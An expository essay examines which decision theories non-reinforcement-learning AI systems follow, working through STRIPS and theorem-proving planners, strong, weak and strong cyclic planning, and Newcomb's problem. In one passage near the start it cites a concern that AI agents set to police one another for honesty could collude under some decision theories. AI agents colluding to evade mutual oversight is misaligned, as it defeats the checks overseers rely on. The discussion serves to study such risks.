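# Which decision theories AI planners, logic-based agents and other systems outside reinforcement learning follow

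## Rules of choice and how to find the one a machine follows

A decision theory is a rule for ranking an agent's options, given what the agent believes about the world and how much it values each possible outcome. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed these rules mostly with people in mind, but computer programs also make choices. A route planner picks one route out of thousands, and a warehouse robot picks an order for its tasks. Each follows some rule, even when no designer wrote that rule down.

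*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) separated two questions about such programs: which decision theory people should want an AI to follow, and which one a given design already implements. The first has a large literature. Oesterheld took up the second for reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The program is never shown the right act and has only the reward to guide it. Oesterheld modelled this as an agent that acts and an overseer that scores it, and found that either one's decision theory can govern the pair's behaviour, depending on what the overseer looks at. The paper ends with open questions, including "what decision theories do other frameworks in AI implement?"

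Systems outside reinforcement learning choose actions in many ways. Goal planners search for steps that lead from the present state to a desired one. Belief-desire-intention agents carry out stored plans they have committed to. Some theoretical agents act on what they can prove about their own choice. Sequence models, which include language models, can produce actions by continuing a record of earlier behaviour.

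Which decision theory a machine follows probably matters little in everyday situations, as Oesterheld grants, because the main theories mostly agree there. Software is a somewhat special case because a program can meet exact copies of itself, and another program can read its source code and predict what it will do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) also raise a safety concern in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Some proposals for keeping AI systems honest have several agents police one another and rely on each to betray the rest, but under some decision theories those agents would collude.

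### Expected utility and its axioms

Most of the debate starts from one rule. Expected-utility maximisation gives every outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. It multiplies each number by the probability that the act leads to that outcome, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest sum:

EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_a(o) is the probability of o supposing the agent does a. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) calls the version with personal probabilities and utilities "the de facto theory of rationality" in artificial intelligence.

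For example, a machine might have to deliver a parcel, with a completed delivery worth 20. Route A costs 10 and always succeeds, so it yields 10. Route B costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.95, so it yields 18 if the parcel arrives and −2 if it doesn't, an average of 0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × (−2) = 17. A machine that maximises expected utility therefore chooses B, and would do so as long as B's chance of success stayed above 0.6.

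A program that stores only a ranking of its goals does not have enough information to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the case of a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry and unencumbered has 10. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

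The best-known defence of averaging is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning prospects with known probabilities, and rests on four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.
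- Continuity: given a best, a middling and a worst prospect, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.
- Independence: blending two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

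All four axioms can be disputed. The usual argument for transitivity, called the money pump, is that someone who ranks three goods in a circle will pay a little for each trade around it and end up with the first good again and less money. Continuity looks doubtful when the worst prospect is death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* answers that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence fits people's actual choices worst. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so no utility function fits both choices.

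### Rules that combine outcomes differently

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected-utility theory, divides that theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", the instruction to combine the two by averaging. A decision rule can keep the outcomes but combine them differently.

Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes its most famous use, by the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing a society without knowing their own place in it would judge each society by its worst position. In the delivery problem, the worst outcome of route A is 10 and that of route B is −2, so maximin selects A. It would do so even if B succeeded 999,999 times in a million. Maximin therefore breaks the continuity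 axiom. The sure 10 lies between B's possible outcomes of 18 and −2, and an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the routes when B's chance of success is 0.6, but maximin selects A unless B is certain to succeed.

That insensitivity is a serious drawback, but it also means that maximin needs less information, which a programmer may want. The rule needs no probabilities, only a list of what could happen and a ranking of the outcomes, so taking the umbrella is the maximin choice under either set of numbers above.

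Maximax picks the option whose best possible outcome is best. Here it picks Route B, whose best outcome is 18, compared with 10 for the alternative. Hardly anyone defends maximax as a standard for people, but a planner that assumes every uncertain step will turn out well behaves much like a maximax chooser.

Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a fixed standard. Its appeal is that a program can stop searching at the first acceptable option, which can reduce computation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) points out that the probabilities, the utilities and the best act can all be hard to compute, and traces the idea of accounting for that difficulty in a theory of choice to I. J. Good and Herbert Simon. In the delivery problem, the standard "never make a loss" allows only route A, and "gain at least 12 on average" allows only route B. "Gain at least 8 on average"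 allows both, so the machine takes whichever it examines first.

Another common rule in planning is to choose the option with the highest chance of success. It selects route A, whose chance of success is 1 rather than 0.95. Formally, this is expected-utility maximisation with a crude utility function that assigns 1 to a delivered parcel and 0 to a lost one and ignores the cost of the trip, although it looks like a cautious relative of maximin. A system that takes route A may therefore depart from the expected-utility verdict either because it combines outcomes differently, as maximin does, or because it values them differently, as this rule does.

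### Supposing an act: conditioning and intervening

The expected-utility formula contains P_a(o), the probability of an outcome o supposing the agent does a. It takes one such probability distribution for each act as given, without specifying how to calculate it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) raises this objection to the formula, which it attributes to the statistician Leonard Savage. The omission is harmless for a chess program, which stands outside the board and affects it only through its moves. But when a machine is part of the world it reasons about, some hidden fact, such as the contents of its own code, may influence both what it does and what happens to it. An act then has effects and is also evidence about the hidden fact.

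To separate the two roles, Everitt and colleagues use a causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. For a hidden state s, an act a and an outcome e, the whole distribution is a product:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The do-operator, written do(a), represents setting the act from outside. It deletes the factor P(a | s), which cuts the arrow from the hidden state to the act, and leaves the other factors unchanged. There are two ways to fill in Savage's blank.

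Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a), where the sum is over the hidden states s.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the intervention: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both maximise expected utility, but their formulas differ in one term, the agent's belief about the hidden state. In EDT this belief depends on the act being considered, and in CDT it does not.

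The rules recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the forecast is right with probability 0.9 whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is measured in dollars.

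Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Taking one box is therefore better, and would be with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. Under CDT, let x be the probability that the million is already in the closed box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 · x, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the closed box holds.

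The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility gives the 90% as the chance of a choice given the forecast, rather than the chance of a forecast given the choice. The two readings coincide if the predictor forecasts each choice half the time. If it forecast one box only a tenth of the time, a one-boxer's chance of finding the million would drop to a half under the encyclopedia's reading.

Savage's formula can favor one box or two, depending on how the person applying it defines the states. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the formula as the model for causal decision theory, because it weights states of the world by probabilities that do not vary with the act, and says it favors two boxes. That is correct if the states are "the million is there" and "the box is empty". But if the states are "the forecast is right" (0.9) and "the forecast is wrong" (0.1), the same formula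 gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. Everitt and colleagues therefore seem right that the formula alone does not settle the answer.

| Rule | Delivery | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | B, 17 to 10 | one box, $900,000 to $101,000 |
| CDT | B, 17 to 10 | two boxes, by $1,000 |
| Maximin | A, 10 to −2 | two boxes, $1,000 to $0 |
| Maximax | B, 18 to 10 | two boxes, $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 |
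| Highest chance of success | A, 1 to 0.95 | if success means getting the million: one box by conditioning, a tie by intervening |
| Satisficing | depends on the standard | depends on the standard |

EDT and CDT agree about the parcel because the choice of route gives no evidence about anything that affects the delivery, apart from the trip itself. More generally, the two theories give each act the same expected utility when acts are probabilistically independent of the background states and both theories use the same chances of each outcome given the state and the act.

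Maximin takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is fallible. If the predictor is perfect, the choice depends on how the agent works out what would follow from each act. An agent that conditions on the act finds only one possible outcome for each choice, $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so maximin takes one box. An agent that treats the act as an intervention, and is unsure of the forecast, must still count an empty box as possible, so maximin takes both. The difference between conditioning and intervention therefore matters even for rules that never compute an average.

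Philosophers disagree about which of the two theories is right. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. One-boxers argue that they end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal reply that the problem rewards irrationality, since the million is either there or not before anyone chooses. Other cases are a problem for EDT. In one, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and infects nobody, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so an agent following EDT would avoid it.

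Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that people arguing over decision theories rarely say what it means for one to do well. The paper proposes comparing theories by the average utility of a population if a policy-maker could set everyone's decision theory. By this measure, if the agents' models are accurate and the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT does better in Newcomb's problem only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. That ratio is 0.001 with the usual prizes, so CDT does better only when the predictor can barely detect which theory its subject follows. This is conceivable for a predictor that works from age and education, but not for one that has the subject's source code.

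### Acts, plans and policies

Rules also differ in whether they rank single acts, plans or policies. A plan fixes a series of steps in advance and may contain branches, while a policy gives an act for every situation. Oesterheld notes that reinforcement learning algorithms choose policies because the value of one act usually depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Extending CDT and EDT to many steps raises further complications, but ranking policies instead of acts can change what the agent chooses even when it decides only once.

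MacDermott and colleagues show this with mechanised causal graphs, in which every variable is paired with a mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies the act it would take on each observation. In Newcomb's problem the forecast depends on that rule, so the graph needs no further "predisposition" to explain why the forecast and the choice match.

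Decision theories differ in two ways. The first is how the agent supposes that it makes a given choice. An evidential theory conditions on the choice, a causal theory intervenes in a model of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes in a model of "logical causes", where changing a program's output changes it wherever the same program runs. The second is what the agent chooses and what it takes as known. An updateful theory picks an act and conditions on what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory picks a decision rule and does not condition on the observation.

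Two more problems distinguish the six combinations. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent plays against another agent with identical source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

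| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updateful (EDT) | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, updateful (CDT) | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Functional, updateful | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

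The fifth row is surprising because an agent that reasons only about physical causes takes one box in Newcomb's problem if it chooses a policy and the predictor responds to that policy. In Transparent Newcomb, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings at $11,000 for CDT and EDT agents and $990,010 for an agent committed in advance to taking one box.

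The theories also differ in the data they need, which may matter more for a machine than their philosophical differences. EDT needs only records of what similar agents did and what resulted. CDT needs something like a randomised trial, with acts assigned in a way no predictor could foresee. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent using a functional theory would find out what it needs to know.

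### What it takes for a program to implement a rule

A program implements a rule in the strong sense if its code computes the rule, using utilities, probabilities, a weighted sum and a comparison. It implements the rule in the weak sense if its behaviour matches what the rule would select over some range of problems, however its code works.

Sjölander defines CDT and EDT in the strong sense. An agent follows EDT if the conditional expectation in its own model determines its act, even if the model is wrong about the world. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) also covers how an agent follows a theory, as well as which one it follows. For each act, the agent builds a "hypothetical", a copy of its world model modified so that it takes that act, and computes the expected utility. CDT, EDT and functional decision theory differ in how they make the copy. The corresponding part of a planner is its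 transition model, which gives the state, or the distribution over states, that follows each act, so it is the natural place to look for how the planner supposes an act.

The weak sense is easy to satisfy, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that any agent with sufficiently orderly preferences can be described as maximising expected utility. But an agent that can be represented by a utility function does not necessarily have one, as the encyclopedia's entry on expected utility points out. The same agent can also be described as having incoherent degrees of belief and maximising something else. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) argues against modelling all behaviour as if it came from utility maximisation, and adds that actual maximisation is not straightforward to implement on a computer either.

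Behaviour alone is also a poor guide because, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) observes, inferring an agent's preferences from its choices requires knowing its beliefs, and inferring its beliefs requires knowing its preferences. A delivery machine that takes route A may be following maximin, maximising its chance of success, or maximising expected utility in the belief that route B works only half the time, which makes B worth 8. It may also be maximising expected utility with the right probability but counting a lost parcel as a further loss of more than 140. An experimenter can separate some of these explanations by changing the problem. If route A fails once in a hundred trips, its worst outcome becomes −10, so a machine following maximin switches to route B, while one maximising its chance of success stays with A.

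As a test, Newcomb's problem has the same weakness. Taking two boxes fits CDT, maximin and maximax, and also EDT in an agent that thinks the predictor is little better than a coin toss. A planner also cannot face the problem until someone has specified what follows from taking one box. If the transition model gives the million a probability of 0.9 after one box and 0.1 after two, a planner that maximises expected utility will take one. If the model gives the same probability after both, the planner will take two, using the same search procedure.

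## Planners that look for a sure way to reach a goal

The earliest goal planners have a transition model but no probabilities or numerical utilities. Their goal test, a crude kind of overseer, accepts or rejects a plan. Many of these planners follow maximin, although their designers did not set out to implement it. This becomes visible when a planner lacks some information about its starting point or the results of its acts.

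### How a STRIPS planner works

Many later planners use some version of the representation introduced with STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the program in *STRIPS* while still building it for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. The program takes three inputs.

- The initial state is a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is at a" and "the box is at b".
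- The goal is a formula that must be true at the end, such as "the box is at c".
- Each operator describes one kind of act. It has a name, a precondition that must hold before the act, a delete list of statements that may stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true.

To work out the state after an act, the program copies the current statements, removes those on the delete list and inserts those on the add list. Suppose the robot is at a, the box is at b, and the goal is to have the box at c. In simplified form, the search goes like this:

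1. The program tries to prove the goal from the current statements and fails, because the box is at b.
2. It looks for an operator that would add the missing statement and finds "push the box from b to c".
3. The precondition of that operator is that the robot and the box are both at b. The robot isn't there yet, so "the robot is at b" becomes a subgoal.
4. The operator "go from a to b" adds that statement, and its own precondition already holds.
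5. The program applies "go" and then "push", and checks that the goal follows from the resulting statements.

If the goal has several parts, STRIPS solves each part separately and then simulates the combined plan (Haddawy and Rendell, 1990, *Planning and decision theory*). If one step undoes the work of another, STRIPS backtracks and tries something else. It never compares two successful plans, so if the search found a long detour to b before a shorter route, the robot would take the detour.

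Most facts about a room stay the same when a robot crosses it. Stating this for every act and every fact takes a huge number of axioms, which is called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it with the frame assumption, a convention that an operator lists only the relations it affects and all others carry over into the next state. The convention saves a lot of computation, but it also commits the planner to treating any fact that no operator lists as one the robot's acts cannot influence.

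### Reading a plan off a proof

STRIPS uses logic only to check what holds within one state. A year earlier, Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, had used a theorem prover called QA3 for the whole task. Green's notation is a version of the situation calculus, in which every changeable fact carries the name of the state where it holds. An act is a function that takes one state and returns the next. Three axioms are enough for a small example:

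- AT(box, b, s₁)
- For every state s, if AT(box, b, s), then AT(box, c, push(box, b, c, s))
- For every state s, if AT(box, c, s), then AT(box, d, push(box, c, d, s))

The user asks whether there is a state in which the box is at d. QA3 assumes that there is none, derives a contradiction, and records the state that produced it: push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s₁)). Read from the inside out, this expression gives the plan, in which the robot pushes the box from b to c and then from c to d.

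A plan found this way comes with a guarantee, because whatever follows from a set of axioms is true in every situation the axioms allow. If the axioms leave open whether a door is locked, a plan that provably works will work in both cases. To compare this with the rules of choice, let S be the set of situations the axioms allow. Let u(π, s) be 1 if plan π reaches the goal from situation s, and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case of a plan is then

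worst(π) = min u(π, s), taken over all s in S.

A proof that π works shows that u(π, s) = 1 for every s in S, so worst(π) = 1. No plan can have a better worst case, so π is a maximin choice. It also maximises expected utility, because its expected utility is 1 under any probability distribution over S. Choosing a sure plan therefore doesn't show whether the planner follows maximin or maximises expected utility with the same two-valued utility function.

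The two rules differ when no plan is sure to succeed. Every plan then has a worst case of 0, so maximin ranks them all equal, while an expected-utility maximiser picks the one most likely to succeed. A planner that accepts only plans proven to reach the goal returns no plan. It satisfices in this respect, because it has a fixed standard, guaranteed success, and stops at the first plan that meets it.

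QA3 may also fail to find a sure plan that exists, because its time and memory are limited. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how the problem is written. Several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and Green reports that many of their versions led to no solution. With a better set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle easily, generating 98 clauses.

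Green also describes a case in which the goal is provably reachable but the proof doesn't give a usable plan. A machine has to get from a to d. Act i takes it to either b or c, and the axioms don't specify which. Act j leads from b to d, and act k leads from c to d. QA3's answer is "i then j, or i then k". Each sequence works in only one of the two cases, but maximin requires a single plan that works in both. No such plan exists unless the machine can observe its position, so Green added axioms for a test. The machine does i, checks where it is, and then does j if it is at b and k otherwise.

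### Strong, weak and strong cyclic plans

Later researchers focused on acts that, like Green's act i, can have several results. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) distinguish three kinds of solution in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*.

- A strong plan reaches the goal in every possible run.
- A weak plan reaches the goal in at least one possible run.
- A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. A run can repeat steps, but it always has some way of finishing, and if it finishes, it finishes at the goal.

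None of these definitions uses probabilities. Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, explains that a designer might leave them out because they are unavailable or because the designer wants a policy that works for all possible results of an act, as a safety condition.

Nau's example is a harbour where a machine unloads an item from a ship, parks it and delivers it. When parked, the item ends up in one of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a transit area. A policy that covers only the first parking area is weak, because the machine has no instruction if the item ends up anywhere else. Adding an action for each of the other places makes the policy strong. Another policy sends the item back from some places for a further attempt. It is strong cyclic because the item may loop several times but can always still reach the goal.

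A strong planner can work backwards from the goal. In Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, the key step takes a set of states S and collects every pair of a state and an act whose possible results all lie in S. At first S contains only the goal states. The planner then adds the states it finds to S and repeats the step. If reaching S has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0, an act's possible results all lie in S exactly when their lowest utility is 1. The code therefore computes maximin, although it contains no utilities. A weak planner needs only one result to lie in S, so it looks for an act whose highest possible utility is 1, which is maximax.

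Strong cyclic planning is harder to classify. *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) uses the example of breaking a coconut, where each hit may or may not break it. "Keep hitting until it breaks" is a strong cyclic plan but not a strong one, because the failures could go on forever.

*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) describes strong planning as treating all acts as adversarial, as if an opponent picked the result, and strong cyclic planning as treating all acts as fair. Under the fairness assumption, the planner ignores any run in which the agent tries an act in the same state infinitely many times and one of the act's possible results never occurs.

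Fairness makes strong cyclic planning agree with a probability calculation. Suppose each hit breaks the coconut with probability 0.1. The chance that it survives n hits is 0.9ⁿ, which is about half a percent after 50 hits and approaches zero as n grows. The plan therefore succeeds with probability 1, as it would for any fixed chance above zero. Its expected utility is 1, the highest possible, but its worst-case utility is 0 if we count the endless run in which the coconut never breaks. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) reports more generally that when the goal is to reach some set of states, the notions of fairness for random and for adversarial environments are interchangeable.

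A strong cyclic planner can therefore find plans that succeed with probability 1 without being given any of the outcome probabilities, as long as they are fixed and above zero. This assumption is reasonable for coconuts, but not for a door that a guard relocks whenever someone tries the handle. Some planners let the designer label each act as fair or adversarial.

### Goals compared with utilities

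Someone who does know the probabilities could replace the demand for a sure plan with a demand for the plan most likely to reach the goal. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, asked when this is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Let c be a complete history of what happens while the agent carries out plan π, let G be the goal, and let U(c) be the utility of the history:

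P(G | π) = Σ P(c | π), summed over the histories that end with G true

EU(π) = Σ U(c) · P(c | π), summed over all histories

Suppose U is a step function, with one high value H for every history that ends with the goal true and one low value L for all others. Then

EU(π) = L + (H − L) · P(G | π),

and the plan with the higher chance of success always has the higher expected utility. Haddawy and Hanks report that step functions are the only utility functions for which this is true of every pair of plans.

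The delivery problem shows why other utility functions fail. Its utility function gives success more than one value, because a delivery by route B is worth more than one by route A. As a result, route A has the lower expected utility even though it is more likely to succeed.

Haddawy and Hanks also surveyed the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996. They found 67 papers that reported a planning algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify, and 55 of these treated all plans that reached the goal as equally good. The survey describes the planners of the 1990s rather than current ones.

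One reason for the popularity of goals is computational. A goal formula tells the planner which operators are relevant and how far a half-built plan still has to go. If the planner knows only which of two finished outcomes is better, it may have to construct whole plans and compare them one by one. Haddawy and Hanks therefore kept explicit goals but put them inside a richer utility function. In its simplest form this is a weighted sum,

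U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + kᵣUᵣ(c),

with one term for each goal and a final term for resources such as fuel, time and money. A goal can now be partly satisfied. Delivering three tons of rock can be better than delivering two, while anything under two tons is useless. With one term for the parcel and another for the cost of the trip, a planner that maximises this function chooses route B. Other planners kept the plain goal and relaxed the demand for proof, such as the one that Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994) present in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, which accepts a plan if its chance of success passes a threshold.

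In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) reject the reading of a goal as a utility function with only two values, one for outcomes that achieve the goal and one for outcomes that don't. They describe a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas, and a two-valued utility function can't represent these differences.

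On their account, a goal is a preference with everything else held equal. If r stands for all the other features of an outcome, G is a goal when "G and r" is at least as good as "not G and r" for every possible r. A set of goals gives only a partial ranking of outcomes. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if both have the same r and the first meets every goal that the second meets. In the delivery problem, r includes the cost of the trip. A parcel delivered for 10 and a parcel lost for 2 differ in r, so the goal of delivery does not rank them. Unless saving money is also a goal, a delivery for 2 does not rank above a delivery for 10 either.

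Whether something is a goal can also depend on how the designer describes the outcomes. Suppose someone prefers to wear a raincoat when it rains and not to wear one when it is dry. If the description treats the raincoat and the rain as separate features, wearing a raincoat is not a goal. Wellman and Doyle construct another description of the same outcomes in which wearing a raincoat is a goal, because it leaves only the comparisons made in the rain.

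### Which axioms the planners break

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are a way to measure how far these rules are from expected-utility maximisation. If only reaching the goal matters, a lottery reduces to its probability of success, and choosing the lottery with the highest probability satisfies all four axioms.

A strong planner sorts these lotteries into two classes, those with p = 1 and all the rest. This ranking is complete and transitive. It also satisfies continuity trivially, because continuity applies only when one prospect ranks strictly between two others, and here there are only two classes. Maximin violates continuity only when outcomes have more than two values, as they do in the delivery problem with costs included.

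Strong and weak planners both violate the independence axiom. A strong planner ranks certain success above certain failure. If each is mixed half and half with certain failure, the chances of success become 0.5 and 0, and the planner ranks the two mixtures equal because neither guarantees success. For a weak planner, the violation appears when each is mixed with certain success instead. The chances are then 1 and 0.5, and the planner ranks the mixtures equal because success is possible in both.

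A fully predictable domain such as the STRIPS robot's has no lotteries, so the continuity and independence axioms don't apply. Goals as Wellman and Doyle define them violate the completeness axiom, since they leave many pairs of outcomes unranked.

| Standard | Choice in the delivery problem | Axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong plan | A | breaks independence; continuity idle |
| Strong cyclic plan | A | breaks independence; continuity idle |
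| Weak plan | A or B, whichever the search finds first | breaks independence; continuity idle |
| Highest probability of the goal | A | breaks none |
| Goals as preferences, all else equal | no ranking | breaks completeness |

The strong cyclic planner rejects route B because a lost parcel is a dead end. If a failed trip instead returned the parcel to the depot and the machine could try again at a cost of another 2, "use route B until it works" would be a strong cyclic plan. Its average cost would be about 2.11 and its expected utility about 17.89. It would cost more than route A only if the first five trips all failed, which has a probability of about one in 3.2 million. A strong planner would still take route A, because no fixed number of trips on route B is certain to deliver the parcel.

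A designer can also include a minimum gain in the goal, such as "finish with a gain of at least t". Route A is then a strong plan for any t up to 10, and route B (without retries) only for t up to −2. The highest t for which a strong plan exists is the best worst-case gain. A designer can therefore apply the full maximin rule with a planner that only handles yes-or-no goals, by raising t step by step until the planner fails.

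### Newcomb's problem as a planning problem

In Newcomb's problem, the planner's output depends on how the modeler describes the problem. One natural version puts the contents of the closed box in the initial state, and the planner doesn't know whether the box is full or empty. The agent can't look inside before choosing, so it needs a plan that works without observation. Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, study this kind of problem, in which a planner looks for a fixed sequence of acts that reaches the goal whatever the uncertain facts are.

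The two operators are "take the closed box" and "take both boxes". Neither has "the closed box is full" on its add list or delete list, so by the frame assumption neither changes what is in the box.

| Act | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the goal is "at least $1,000", taking both boxes is a strong plan because it succeeds in both columns, while taking only the closed box is a weak plan. If the goal is "at least $1,000,000", both acts succeed if the closed box is full and fail if it is empty, so both are weak plans and there is no strong plan. A weak planner takes whichever it finds first. In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, so it meets any goal of the form "at least t dollars" that taking one box meets.

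Like the do-operator in CDT, the frame assumption here keeps the set of possible hidden states the same whichever act the planner considers. But the planner isn't following CDT, because it applies maximin to those states instead of averaging over them. This version of the problem doesn't include the predictor's accuracy.

Whoever writes the planning file could instead list the box's contents as an effect of the act. With a perfect predictor, "take the closed box" would have "the closed box is full" on its add list, and "take both boxes" would have "the closed box is empty". STRIPS has no rule against this, even though the act comes too late to cause the contents. As Haddawy and Rendell point out, its logic does not represent causation, so the add list shows what will be true after an act but not why.

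Taking one box now yields $1,000,000 for certain, and taking both yields $1,000. For the goal "at least $1,000,000", taking one box is a strong plan and taking both isn't even a weak one. For the goal "at least $1,000", both acts are strong plans, so the order of the search determines which one the planner returns.

The reversal depends on the predictor being perfect. If the predictor sometimes errs, taking one box can yield $1,000,000 or $0, and taking both can yield $1,001,000 or $1,000. These are the same amounts as in the table, so a strong planner with the goal "at least $1,000" again takes both boxes. Raising the predictor's accuracy from 90% to 99.999% doesn't change this, because the planner doesn't use probabilities. But a modeller who leaves out a 0.001% error rate as negligible makes the predictor perfect, which can change the planner's choice.

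In practice these decisions are written in a text file, usually in PDDL. *Extending PDDL to nondeterminism, limited sensing and iterative conditional plans*, by Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, calls PDDL the de facto standard modelling language for classical planning. The person who writes the file decides whether the contents belong to the initial state or to the effects, possibly without noticing the choice. A language model can also write the file from a description in ordinary English, and its output then settles the question unless the user's instructions specify the encoding or someone checks the file. A proof that the plan works doesn't test this choice, because it shows only that the plan works in the world the file describes.

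### A worst-case rule that takes one box

A program that maximises its worst-case payoff can take one box even when the predictor is fallible, if its model of the world includes the predictor's accuracy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built agents of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, though these agents are reinforcement learners rather than goal planners.

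Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind these agents, separates uncertainty that the agent can assign probabilities to from uncertainty that it can't. The agent averages over the first kind and assumes the worst about the second. In one experiment, the agent chose between two arms of a gambling machine. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

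For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor reads the agent's policy and forecasts its choice with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1. An agent that always takes one box earns 10α on average, and an agent that always takes both earns 10(1 − α) + 1 = 11 − 10α. These averages are equal at α = 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent made the better choice on either side of that point, taking one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

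Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent takes one box for the right reason, whereas EDT makes the same choice without modelling the causal structure accurately. In this experiment, however, the agent's calculation is the same as EDT's. Its world model contains all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and lets the forecast depend on the policy, so the agent has nothing to learn. The agent also seems to have only one hypothesis, in which case the worst expected value is the same as the expected value. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a model in which the forecast depends on the policy, and gives little evidence about maximin.

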